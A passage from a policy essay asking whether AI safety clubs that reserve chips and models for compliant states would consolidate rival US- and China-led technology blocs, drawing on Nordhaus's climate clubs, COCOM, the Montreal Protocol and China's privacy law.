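# Whether AI safety clubs would consolidate rival US-led and China-led technology blocs

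## AI safety clubs and the two predictions about blocs

An AI safety club is a group of states that reserves some benefit, such as advanced chips, AI models or access to its markets, for states that meet agreed AI safety rules. No such club exists as of October 2026. Researchers have proposed them since 2023, usually with the United States and its allies at the centre, because firms in those countries supply most of the hardware needed for the most capable AI systems (frontier models).

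The United States and China lead the world in AI, and their technology industries are already separating. The US government uses export controls to keep the country's best chips from China. These laws require government permission to send a technology abroad. China is expanding its own chip industry, and Chinese firms supply AI models to the rest of the world. Swing states are countries that have significant ties to both powers and have not settled on one side's suppliers and rules.

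An AI safety club would offer states benefits if they met its conditions. Critics expect bloc consolidation, in which ties within each group of states grow, ties between the groups shrink, and states that join one group lose access to the other. Supporters expect the benefits to draw undecided states, and perhaps China itself, toward common safety rules.

### What a club is

The theory comes from climate economics. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) defined a club as a voluntary group whose members share the cost of producing something like a public good. He listed four conditions for a club to succeed: the members have something to share, each gains more than it pays in dues, they can exclude or penalise non-members at little cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave. Military alliances fit this model, as does the world trading system, whose members lower their own barriers and get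 access to each other's markets.

Nordhaus wanted to explain why climate treaties fail. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, and most of the benefit goes to others. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets its carbon price at its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. If that damage is $25, a country with a tenth of world output sets a price of $2.50. With countries of realistic sizes, the carbon price without coordination is about 12 percent of the price under full cooperation. Treaties without penalties barely help, because as more countries join, the common price rises and each member saves more by dropping out. When Nordhaus assumed identical countries, only coalitions of two or three were stable.

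His remedy is a uniform penalty tariff of a few percent on all exports from non-members to the club, whatever their carbon content. He calculated whether the United States would gain by joining a club with a target carbon price of $25 a ton, assuming the other high-income countries had joined. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out, but with a 4 percent tariff it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining. Of that $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion is tariff damage that the United States avoids by joining, and $36.7 billion is its gain from levying the tariff on the countries still outside.

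Nordhaus then ran 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff through a model with 15 regions. He counted a coalition as stable only if no group of regions could gain by switching sides together. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At target prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 percent or more brought in all 15. Tariffs were less effective at higher target prices, because complying costs more as the target rises but a given tariff does no more harm. At $50, the club needed a 5 percent tariff to get over 90 percent of the possible gains, and at $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region. At moderate tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 club, because most regions chose to accept the penalty and the few members could not impose much of one. A strict AI safety standard could fail in the same way.

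Two of Nordhaus's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. First, he allowed only one coalition, partly because a single global treaty seemed the natural case for climate and partly to limit computation. One coalition gives 32,768 possible memberships to check, against roughly a trillion arrangements if several coalitions can form. He noted that trade associations and military alliances do split into several groups. Second, he assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, since his treaty would come with changes to trade law forbidding it. China can retaliate, and it can lead its own coalition. His result therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a modest penalty can fill a club when outsiders have no other club to join.

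The penalties also differ, because a small tariff benefits the country that levies it, while refusing to sell chips costs the seller revenue. Nordhaus drew the same contrast between tariffs and European sanctions on Russian energy firms, which would probably raise energy prices in Europe. In his American example, tariff gains accounted for about 70 percent of the shift in favor of joining. A club that withheld chips would have no equivalent gain.

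### The proposals for AI

The most detailed design is the certification scheme proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than firms, on whether their laws meet minimum standards and whether their regulators can enforce them. In the version outlined, each country would license the development and deployment of models above a computing threshold (for example, 10^24 operations), the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified states would refuse AI products whose supply chains include uncertified jurisdictions, and would not export chips or models to those jurisdictions.

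Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each state's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results, while national regulators impose the penalties. The United States and China are political rivals, but both apply ICAO standards through their own laws. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of the standards, and China's aviation law recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum.

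Trager and colleagues also suggest a stronger version, in which a state cannot be certified unless its own law contains the import and export restrictions. Governments normally struggle to find the political will to punish a treaty-breaker. This rule would make punishment the default, so they would need political will to avoid it. However, the stronger version would be harder to launch and somewhat brittle, since the departure of a few key markets could set off a wave of others.

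*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same tools more tentatively. One of the four possible institutions it describes, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. To get states to take part, its members could make access to AI technology or computing power depend on participation, or restrict AI imports from uncertified countries. Another, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would build or buy advanced systems and could offer access to them to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

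*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the proposal that looks most like a complete club, with dues, benefits and a penalty. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems (especially with countries in the Global South), and keep high-risk systems from non-members, largely through export controls on chips and cloud computing. Benefit-sharing compensates members for following the rules, and the controls stop outsiders from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thought this threat was credible because, when he wrote, the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

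The benefits could include subsidised model access, reserved computing capacity and cash. O'Keefe warns against handing over anything a state could keep after defecting, such as chips or model weights (a model's trained parameters). This limits the offer's appeal, because a government worried about being cut off later will want benefits it could keep.

### Safety conditions and alliance conditions

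A club can set two kinds of entry condition. A safety condition concerns how a state builds, tests, secures or uses AI, such as a requirement to license large training runs, and any state could in principle meet it. An alliance condition concerns whom a state sides with or buys from, such as a demand to drop Chinese suppliers. The AI Diffusion Rule, an American chip regulation that the Trump administration signalled it would repeal, relied largely on alliance conditions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), close US allies faced almost no restrictions under the rule, while arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, could not get the chips at all.

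On paper, the proposed clubs' requirements are about safety. O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to keep the three commitments. Trager and colleagues want the governing board to include states with and without frontier AI, and they want decision procedures that guard against using the organization for political ends outside its mandate.

Safety clubs could still set conditions based on alliances. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join, and says the club could at first look much like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls. Trager and colleagues say in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary for receiving chips but not sufficient, because existing restrictions appear to also depend on other factors. In that case, China could pass every safety test and still receive no chips, which would leave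 it little reason to take the tests.

A club's enforcement rules could also consolidate blocs, though less obviously. Suppose certified states must refuse AI products with any uncertified jurisdiction in the supply chain, and China is uncertified. Every member then has to keep Chinese models out of whatever it sells to other members. A rule written entirely in terms of safety would in effect require members to drop Chinese suppliers, whether China chose to stay out or nobody would certify it. The effect on blocs therefore depends heavily on whether the rival has a realistic way to qualify, which the text of the safety standard alone will not settle.

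### The prediction that a club draws states in

Trager and colleagues state this view most clearly. They argue that if most large markets required certification, any state with a commercial AI industry would badly want it. Each new member closes its market to outsiders, so the incentive to join grows as the club does. Joining need not cost a poor country much, because the organization could monitor firms on behalf of governments that lack the capacity. They cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

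They think a club that starts small can grow. They recommend that a few states start one in parallel with broader negotiations. They expect the smaller agreement to help the larger one along, because everyone in the broader talks would know that the club's founders could fall back on the smaller agreement if those talks failed.

States may also adopt the club's rules without joining. Ho and colleagues give the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Many states that are not full members follow its standards because they see them as in their own interest. This would be convergence, in which a rival's rules come to resemble the club's whether or not the rival joins. For China, this may be the more likely form of success, since China would not have to sign a document drafted in Washington.

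O'Keefe puts more weight on the inducement than on the threat. A developing country that expects AI to widen its gap with rich countries has reason to accept safety rules in exchange for models, computing capacity and help in using them. He would let the likely recipients decide what to ask for and involve them from the start. He also sees some initial openness in China to preventing AI competition from ending in a global catastrophe. In its strongest form, the argument is that most governments want frontier AI far more than they mind safety rules, and that a club controlling the supply could grow until even China would rather qualify than lose markets.

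### The prediction that a club hardens the blocs

Ho and colleagues briefly present the opposite view. They write that countries that already agree with one another may form governance clubs, which makes decisions easier but may make it harder to enlist other countries later. They do not explain why. One plausible reason is that the founders write the rules around their own laws and industries, so a country that joins later must accept terms it had no part in setting, from a group it may regard as hostile.

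Harvard JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a student comment on O'Keefe's essay, warns more bluntly that exclusion could backfire if the excluded states achieve independence in chips and AI, and that the result could be rival coalitions and a new "cold war" dynamic. The comment still supports Chips for Peace. It proposes inviting states that are not like-minded but could become technologically independent, a group that must include China. Ho and colleagues also want international standards, so both sources support some version of a club and make the prediction as a warning about how to build one.

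O'Keefe himself accepts much of the mechanism. He expects the club to compete with more laissez-faire offers of technology from China, and he notes that China is trying to build an independent semiconductor industry despite the controls. The club's threat is a reason to invest in an outside option, meaning whatever a state can obtain without joining, and that option in turn weakens the threat.

The swing states have their own reasons to resist. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) describes how the governments of South Korea, Singapore and India do not know which technology or rules will prevail. Committing early could lock them into the wrong suppliers, incompatible regulations or the wrong political side. They therefore delay, side with one power only on selected matters, and act as go-betweens for the competing regimes. A club that forces a choice takes this strategy away from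 them. Some would pick the club and others China, and the two sides would lose their go-betweens.

The strongest version of the critics' argument is that exclusion becomes less effective the more it is used, even if the club's founders act in good faith. States that cannot buy from the club finance a rival industry, which makes later exclusions easier to bear and wins customers by attaching no safety conditions. Critics conclude that this would leave two blocs with safety rules in only one, which would be worse for safety than a looser arrangement covering both.

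### What a club would add to an existing rivalry

The blocs are forming without any safety club. According to Tran, governments treat supply chains as security matters, technical standards compete, and staying non-aligned has become increasingly difficult. But the split is far from complete. Unlike the two sides of the Cold War, the United States and China still depend on each other through trade and finance.

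The London think tank Chatham House reported that competition between the United States and China had stalled discussions of global AI governance. The United States preferred to shield its companies from regulation, and China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Each country also has its own grouping. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, coordinates the AI supply chain, and China's initiative produced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026.

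The question is therefore how much the blocs would consolidate with a safety club compared with how much they would without one. If a club were founded tomorrow and two blocs existed five years later, this would be very little evidence that the club had consolidated them, because they might well have existed anyway.

The difference could even be negative. Access to American chips now depends partly on a country's relations with Washington. If a club replaced that political test with one based on security and model evaluations, a swing state could get chips without choosing a side. If the club instead added its safety rules to the existing political test, the same state would have to pass two tests instead of one. Critics and supporters often have different kinds of club in mind, and specifying the baseline and the entry terms resolves part of their disagreement.

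Chatham House also found that middle powers put access to frontier technology ahead of regulating it, and that anxiety about access has made them less interested in strict governance. This supports the case for clubs, since it means that conditional access is a strong inducement. But a government that cares mainly about access will take it from whoever asks for less in return.

### A worked example

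The following numbers are invented for illustration. A swing state is deciding whether to join a club. Club access is worth V to it, and dealing with the rival side is worth R. Because some of what the two sides supply is the same (a second chatbot adds little to the first), having both is worth V + R − s, where s is the overlap. Complying with the club's safety rules reduces the state's payoff by C.

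Under a safety condition alone, the state may join and keep dealing with the rival. It joins if V + R − s − C exceeds R. Under an alliance condition it has to give up the rival, and it joins only if V − C exceeds R. Let V be 10 and C be 3, and take three states that differ in their ties to the rival:

| Ties to the rival | R | s | Value of staying out | Value of joining, safety condition only | Value of joining, alliance condition |
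| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 6 | 4 | 6 | 9 (joins) | 7 (joins) |
| Strong | 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 (joins) | 7 (refuses) |
| Strong, and a near-substitute for the club | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 (refuses) | 7 (refuses) |

R appears on both sides of the safety-only inequality and cancels, so the state joins if V − C, here 7, exceeds the *overlap* s. Under the alliance condition, 7 must exceed all of R. Since s cannot be larger than R, every state that joins under the alliance condition would also join without it. Dropping the condition also adds states with s below 7 and R above 7, like the state in the middle row.

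The state with moderate ties joins either club. Under the alliance condition, it cuts its dealings with the rival and ends up with 7, compared with 9 in the safety-only club. Both clubs would look equally successful by number of members, but a count of ties across the blocs would show consolidation under the alliance condition.

The bottom row suggests that a pure safety condition does not always remove the danger. Here the rival supplies nearly everything the club does, so the state has little reason to comply. If it bought from both sides before the club opened, it had 10 + 9 − 8 = 11. Now it can have 8 inside or 9 outside, so it stays outside and loses its link to the club's suppliers, although nobody asked it to choose a side. Chinese open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with enough hardware can run, tend to move states toward this row.

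The example leaves out the value of a safer world because the state enjoys that whether or not it joins. This free-rider problem is why a club needs to offer a private benefit. A penalty on outsiders, like the tariff in Nordhaus's model, affects the decision in the same way as an increase in V.

### How two stable blocs can form

R has been fixed so far, but it probably grows with the number of states that stay outside, because a larger outside market supports more suppliers, more shared standards and more engineers who know the rival's tools. *Climate Clubs* models a similar effect of size on the club's side, where a small club can impose only a small penalty.

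In an example with ten swing states and a club with an alliance condition, V − C is still 7. For the five states that lean toward the club, the value of dealing with the rival, R, is 2 plus 0.5 for every other state outside the club. For the five that lean toward the rival, R is 6 plus the same 0.5 per state. The club-leaning states always join, because their R is only 6.5 even if all nine others stay out. A rival-leaning state joins if it would be the only state outside, since R is then 6, but stays out if the other four rival-leaning states do, since R is then 8.

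When states decide one at a time, the same preferences can produce two stable outcomes. In one, all ten states are in the club. In the other, the states split five and five. A rival-leaning state's payoff would then fall from 8 to 7 if it joined the club, and a club-leaning state's would fall from 7 to 4.5 if it left. Which outcome occurs depends on the starting point and on what each government expects the others to do. Under Nordhaus's stricter test, in which groups can move together, only the split is stable. The five rival-leaning states can leave the universal club together and each go from 7 to 8, but no group can gain by moving away from the split.

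Suppose instead that the club has no alliance condition and that the overlap for the rival-leaning states is R − 2, as in the first two rows of the table. With four others outside, such a state has an R of 8 and an overlap s of 6, so joining is worth 9 and staying out is worth 8. It joins whatever the others do, and the second bloc never forms. This result holds only while the overlap stays below 7. Better Chinese substitutes could push the overlap past 7, and the safety-only club would then lose these states as well.

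A club that keeps its alliance condition can also try to prevent the split by offering rival-leaning states extra benefits to join. The first state needs a little more than 1, the second a little more than 0.5 and the third almost nothing. So few states then remain outside that the last two join without extra benefits. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing might work this way if it went early to the states with the best Chinese offers, though if the payments stopped, all five could gain by leaving together. Nordhaus excluded such transfers from his model because unrestricted bargaining over shares makes any coalition unstable. China can also offer payments, and on these numbers it would have to keep only three of the five states.

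## COCOM and the Montreal Protocol: one regime built against rivals, one that took them in

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) restricted Western technology exports to the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 to 1994 and never admitted a state it targeted. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. China and India stayed out at first, but both had joined by 1992.

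### How COCOM worked

Western governments relied on better technology to counter the Warsaw Pact, rather than trying to match its troops and conventional weapons. *Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) explains that this strategy committed them to controlling exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023), the Americans realised that restrictions would fail unless they also covered the countries that received American technology and the other countries that could supply it.

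COCOM was an informal arrangement with no treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written agreement had ever existed. COCOM started work in January 1950 with seven members, had 15 by 1953 and ended with 17: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Sweden and Switzerland, major alternative suppliers of some controlled goods, stayed out to protect their neutrality. They still cooperated informally, if unpredictably, because neither wanted a serious confrontation with the members.

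COCOM kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most arguments were about the industrial list, which included computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial goods without an exception, to sell a second group only in fixed quantities, and to monitor how buyers used a third. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had fallen to 118 by July 1958 and was about 150 in the 1970s.

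Exceptions to COCOM's export controls required unanimous approval, so any member could block a sale. In practice members approved nearly all of them, rejecting only 31 of 1,087 requests in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. But the Americans also led the world in computers and wanted to sell them, and by 1978 they accounted for 500 of the 1,035 approved exceptions. Allied officials thought it hypocritical of the United States to object to other members' sales while receiving so many exceptions itself.

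COCOM had no power to punish a member, but the United States at first had leverage through aid. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, when Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under the Battle Act, a US law, countries that shipped embargoed goods could lose their aid, but no president ever cut it off.

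### The looser treatment of China

COCOM's members at first treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union. From 1952 a separate committee administered the stricter controls, known as the "China differential", which the allies abandoned in 1957. The United States kept its own version into the 1970s, and China bought from other members what American firms were not allowed to sell, as Lee (1985) described in *1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations*. American firms lost the sales, and the restriction did little for American security.

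*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses archives from several countries to trace how these controls broke down. In 1969 COCOM introduced a differential covering 42 items to hinder Chinese nuclear weapons testing. By March 1975 members had removed every item except the computer. Japan, France and Britain competed for the Chinese market but needed one another's consent to sell restricted machines, so they negotiated the end of the embargo within the committee that enforced it.

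One French sale shows how the bargaining went. In 1974 the French subsidiary of an American computer company agreed to sell China a Cyber 172, a powerful machine for processing seismic data in offshore oil exploration. Washington worried that the Chinese military would use it, and China refused on-site inspections. Under the eventual compromise, a company technician would stay on site for 18 months but would not have unrestricted access to the computer. The US government approved the sale in October 1976, and the machine arrived in September 1979. The conditions concerned how China used the computer rather than its allegiance, and they took more than a year to settle even though they covered a single machine at a known location.

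The larger change came as American relations with Moscow worsened in 1979, and had little to do with safeguards. That year, the US Defense Department changed its guidelines so that it could approve some computers for China that it would refuse to the Soviet Union. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the other COCOM members came to accept this "China tilt". The U.S. House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* dates the policy of giving China higher levels of technology than the Soviet Union to 1981. In December 1985, The Wall Street Journal reported in *Cocom agrees to ease some export to China* that members had agreed to a further relaxation. As a result, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987), a "green zone" of goods likely to win approval had expanded to 30 categories, and American cases for China going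 to COCOM fell from 287 in January 1986 to 187 in April 1987.

The preference stopped expanding after the Tiananmen Square massacre in June 1989. By 1992, with the Soviet Union gone, the United States was proposing to end the preference by giving the former Soviet republics better treatment, according to a British government file, FCO (1992). China faced what this report calls an alliance condition. Its access improved when it was useful against Moscow, and Chinese officials could not have earned the same terms just by running their computer centres more transparently.

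### The Toshiba-Kongsberg breach

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The sales broke COCOM's rules, and an American investigation linked them to quieter Soviet submarines, which NATO found harder to track. The affair became public in 1987.

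COCOM could not impose penalties, so it left punishment to governments. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and Japan tightened its export law. The two firms, both in loyal member states, had undone part of a control that the 13 other member governments had also agreed to. A chip club would have the same weakness, since its controls would be only as good as the least careful member's licensing and customs work.

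### Soviet self-reliance and allied unity

Critics of clubs predict that excluding a country will push it to build its own industry. The clearest COCOM-era example is the 1962 embargo on large steel pipe, which the United States sought in order to delay a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse to agree in COCOM. West Germany forced its companies to cancel contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. According to the 1979 congressional study, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipemaking.

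This supports the critics, but steel pipe is much easier to make than an advanced computer. After three decades of controls, Soviet buyers in the 1980s were still willing to break Western law to get milling machines, which suggests that exclusion had not made them self-sufficient in precision tools. According to the same study, some officials at the time thought the Soviet Union would have been militarily stronger without COCOM, while others thought it better to keep the Soviets dependent on Western technology than to force them to do without it.

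COCOM probably had only a modest effect on the blocs themselves. The researchers asked officials and businessmen in West Germany, France and Japan whether anything would change if COCOM disappeared, and the usual answer was "yes, but not much." Their governments would still have controlled military exports, and the Soviet Union could not have bought much more, because it had too little to sell in return. These interviews were impressionistic, and people who wanted looser rules had a reason to play down what the rules achieved. Still, they are a useful reminder that COCOM's effect should be measured against a Europe that the Cold War had already divided when COCOM began.

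COCOM strained relations between the United States and its allies but did not break them. The allies suspected the United States of using security reviews to delay competitors' sales, and American executives suspected allied firms of evading the rules. After the pipe embargo, many Europeans believed its real aim had been to protect American oil companies. Yet nobody wanted to dissolve the committee while the Soviet threat remained, partly because it was informal enough that a government could ignore it when it cared strongly about a sale.

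The members closed COCOM on 31 March 1994, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Moves to Simplify Overseas Technology Sales* that they had failed to agree on a successor. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996, with 33 members including Russia but not China. Each member decides for itself what to license, so members can no longer veto each other's exports as they could under COCOM. Russia, a former rival, joined only after the Soviet state had collapsed, and export controls probably contributed little to that collapse.

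### The Montreal Protocol's trade measures

The Montreal Protocol limits substances that destroy the ozone layer, originally chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and halons in fire extinguishers. A country that kept producing them would damage the ozone layer above everyone, and factories might move there to escape the rules.

Article 4 dealt with this by restricting trade with non-parties. The original wording, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required every party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export to non-parties at all. Industrial countries could, but those exports counted against their own consumption allowance under Article 3, which East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR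 (1989), printed in full. Article 3 defined a country's "consumption" as its production plus imports minus exports, with each substance weighted by how much ozone it destroys. From 1993, exports to non-parties were no longer subtracted, so a country that produced 100 units and sold 20 to a non-party would be treated as having consumed 100 rather than 80.

The amended text of Article 4 replaced this with a flat export ban from 1993. It also extended the trade rules to substances added later. A state that has not accepted the limits on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance, so a government can't accept limits only on the chemicals that are easy to give up and keep trading freely in the rest.

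The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and any party that did not formally object to the list had to ban imports of those products from non-parties. For products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, the treaty only required the parties to study whether a ban was feasible. In 1993 they decided that it was not. The supply-chain rule that Trager and colleagues propose for AI is closer to a ban on products made with the chemicals.

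Two other provisions made exclusion less hostile. A non-party could trade like a member if a meeting of the parties found that it complied with the treaty's limits and had submitted the data to prove it. COCOM offered the Soviet Union no comparable way to qualify. The Montreal Protocol also required members to discourage exports of CFC production technology to non-parties, but it let them share technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals.

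### The grace period, the fund, and the accession of China and India

Developing countries had contributed little to the damage, and the *Montreal Protocol*'s preamble acknowledged that they would need "special provision". Under Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person per year could delay compliance by ten years. In the meantime, it could use the chemicals for basic domestic needs and, as a party, keep trading with the other members.

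China and India did not consider this enough. Both planned to give far more households refrigerators, and neither wanted to pay to convert new factories to solve a problem that rich countries had created. They asked for money and for access to the substitute technology. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, argued at the London negotiations in June 1990 that the countries that had done the damage should pay to repair it.

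The London meeting gave them most of what they asked for. The parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries would pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. The initial budget was $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. In the amended treaty, the parties also committed to transfer substitutes and related technology on fair and favourable terms, and acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this help.

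China acceded to the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, each accepting the London amendment when it joined. Their stated objections had been about fairness, cost and technology, and they joined once the treaty addressed those objections. Neither had to change its foreign policy, and the only countries they had to stop buying from were those that stayed outside the ozone rules.

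### Why Montreal worked

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives the trade measures much of the credit. He argues that, as in the ten-state example above, a trade ban hurts outsiders more as more countries join. The Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so the group was large from the start. The threat of a ban was also credible because members had their own reason to stop production from moving to non-parties.

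The trade ban alone, however, was not enough to bring in China and India. They had known about it since 1987, and the import ban took effect in January 1990, but they joined only after the London meeting had settled the fund. The ban may still have made the fund much cheaper. Without it, China could have stayed out, kept its CFC factories and exported refrigerators to the whole world, and about $40 million would have been a poor offer. I think the ban had already made staying out unattractive, and the money then persuaded both countries to join.

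Cheap substitutes also mattered, and they are the main reason to be careful about generalising from the Montreal Protocol. Before the treaty, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States by many times its cost, even if other countries did nothing. Nordhaus's climate club has to overcome the opposite incentive, which is to let other countries make the cuts. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. But companies had not finished developing the substitutes in 1987. The treaty gave them a reason to do so by guaranteeing a market, so some of the cheapness was a result of the agreement.

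The last explanation is that the Protocol targeted no state. This was probably necessary for China and India to join, since a government is unlikely to join a group formed to contain it. It can't have been sufficient, because the 1987 text also targeted no state and both countries refused it. Comparing COCOM with Montreal doesn't isolate this factor, because the two regimes also differed in money, subject and military stakes. How COCOM's treatment of China changed is a little more informative. The technology and the membership stayed much the same, but China's access changed when the perceived enemy did.

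### How far the comparison carries to AI

A club that controlled advanced chips would have trade leverage similar to Montreal's. It would also face the same problem of leakage, because a developer facing strict rules in one country may train its models in another. However, CFC producers in member states were withholding a product they were already giving up, while chip companies would be turning away customers for their most profitable goods. This is closer to the position of COCOM's members, who spent decades looking for ways to sell restricted goods.

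An AI agreement would be harder to verify than the Montreal Protocol. CFCs are physical substances, and the Protocol requires detailed reporting on them and licences for trade, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. Smuggling is possible, but the parties agree on what to count and how to weight each substance by its ozone-depletion score. AI regulators can count chips and perhaps estimate the computing power used for a large training run, but they have no equivalent score for the danger of a finished model, and anyone with access to its weights can easily copy them.

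Substitutes are also less obvious for AI than for CFCs. A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, so consumers gave up very little. A safer AI model might likewise do the same work as a less safe one, and sharing safety techniques with outsiders would then copy one of the Protocol's better ideas. If safety instead means slower development or withheld capabilities, members give up something they want, and a fund to compensate late joiners would have to be far larger than $240 million. The grace period doesn't transfer easily either. A country with few refrigerators could wait ten years without doing much harm, but exempting a country close to the AI frontier would exempt some of the systems the rules are meant to control.

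The largest difference between AI and the chemicals controlled under Montreal is military value. Armed forces used halons to put out fires, but no government thought CFCs would decide a war. AI is much closer to computers, which were the last item left in the China differential. Disputes over their inspection and end use continued for years after China had become a partner against Moscow. Even if a club's conditions were as neutral as Montreal's, its members would have to accept that a rival would become stronger by meeting them. COCOM's members accepted this for China only while they and China had a common enemy.

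## China's privacy law after the GDPR

China accepted the Montreal Protocol's rules by joining it, but adopted much of Europe's data protection law without joining a comparable agreement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how companies and public bodies use information about people. Most of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which took effect in November 2021, resembles the GDPR. Supporters of AI safety clubs hope that rivals will adopt a club's rules in the same way. Whether this case should encourage them depends on why China copied the rules and what changed afterwards.

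### The two laws compared

The table compares the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) with DigiChina's translation of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy.

| Subject | GDPR | PIPL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach beyond the border | Article 3: foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there | Article 3: foreign organisations that provide products or services to people in China or analyse their activities, plus other cases that Chinese law may specify |
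| Legal grounds for using data | Article 6: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task, legitimate interests | Article 13: consent, contract or personnel management, legal duties, emergencies, news reporting, information already public, other cases that Chinese law may specify |
| Individual rights | Articles 12–22: access, correction, deletion, restriction, portability, objection, protection from purely automated decisions | Articles 24 and 44–50: broadly the same, with some rights for the next of kin of people who have died |
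| Transfers abroad | Articles 44–50: EU approval of the destination, or safeguards such as a standard contract | Articles 38–40: a state security assessment, certification or a standard contract, plus separate consent |
| Maximum fine | Article 83: €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Article 66: 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue |

The rules on foreign organisations are the clearest sign of copying. Li and Chen (2023), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, found that the European Commission first proposed the two tests in these rules in 2012, and that no Chinese legislation contained similar phrases before the PIPL's 2020 draft. Both laws also define personal information around an "identified or identifiable" person and exempt household use, but these features are older than the GDPR. The household exemption goes back to a Swedish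 law of 1982, so part of what looks like the GDPR's influence comes from earlier European law.

A company in the EU may use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not override. The PIPL has no such ground, so companies in China probably need consent more often. But the government can add grounds by regulation.

People in China have nearly the same rights against companies as Europeans do, and they can sue if a company refuses a request. Their rights against the state are weaker. Chinese state bodies must normally tell people when using their data, but Article 35 exempts them where this would impede their duties, and Article 45 then removes the right to see the data too. An exemption is not unusual in itself, since the GDPR also excludes policing, which a separate EU directive covers.

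The larger difference is who enforces the rules. Every EU member must have an independent supervisory authority. In China, the lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. Under Article 68, if a state body breaks the law, its superiors or the regulators are responsible for correcting it.

### What China added

The GDPR mostly leaves companies to judge whether data will be safe abroad, with regulators checking afterwards, whereas Chinese law requires the state to assess the largest and most sensitive transfers first. Under Article 40, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that hold data on many people must store it in China and normally have to pass a CAC security assessment before sending it abroad. Legal experts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China’s privacy law borrows a page from Europe’s GDPR* thought that guarding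 data within the country's borders in this way went further than the GDPR.

Article 41 forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese authorities' approval. The EU's rule is milder. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order for personal data has no automatic effect, but a European company may still comply without a government's permission if it has a valid ground under the GDPR. European regulators finalised guidelines on such requests in June 2025, according to *Data Transfers In 2025* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

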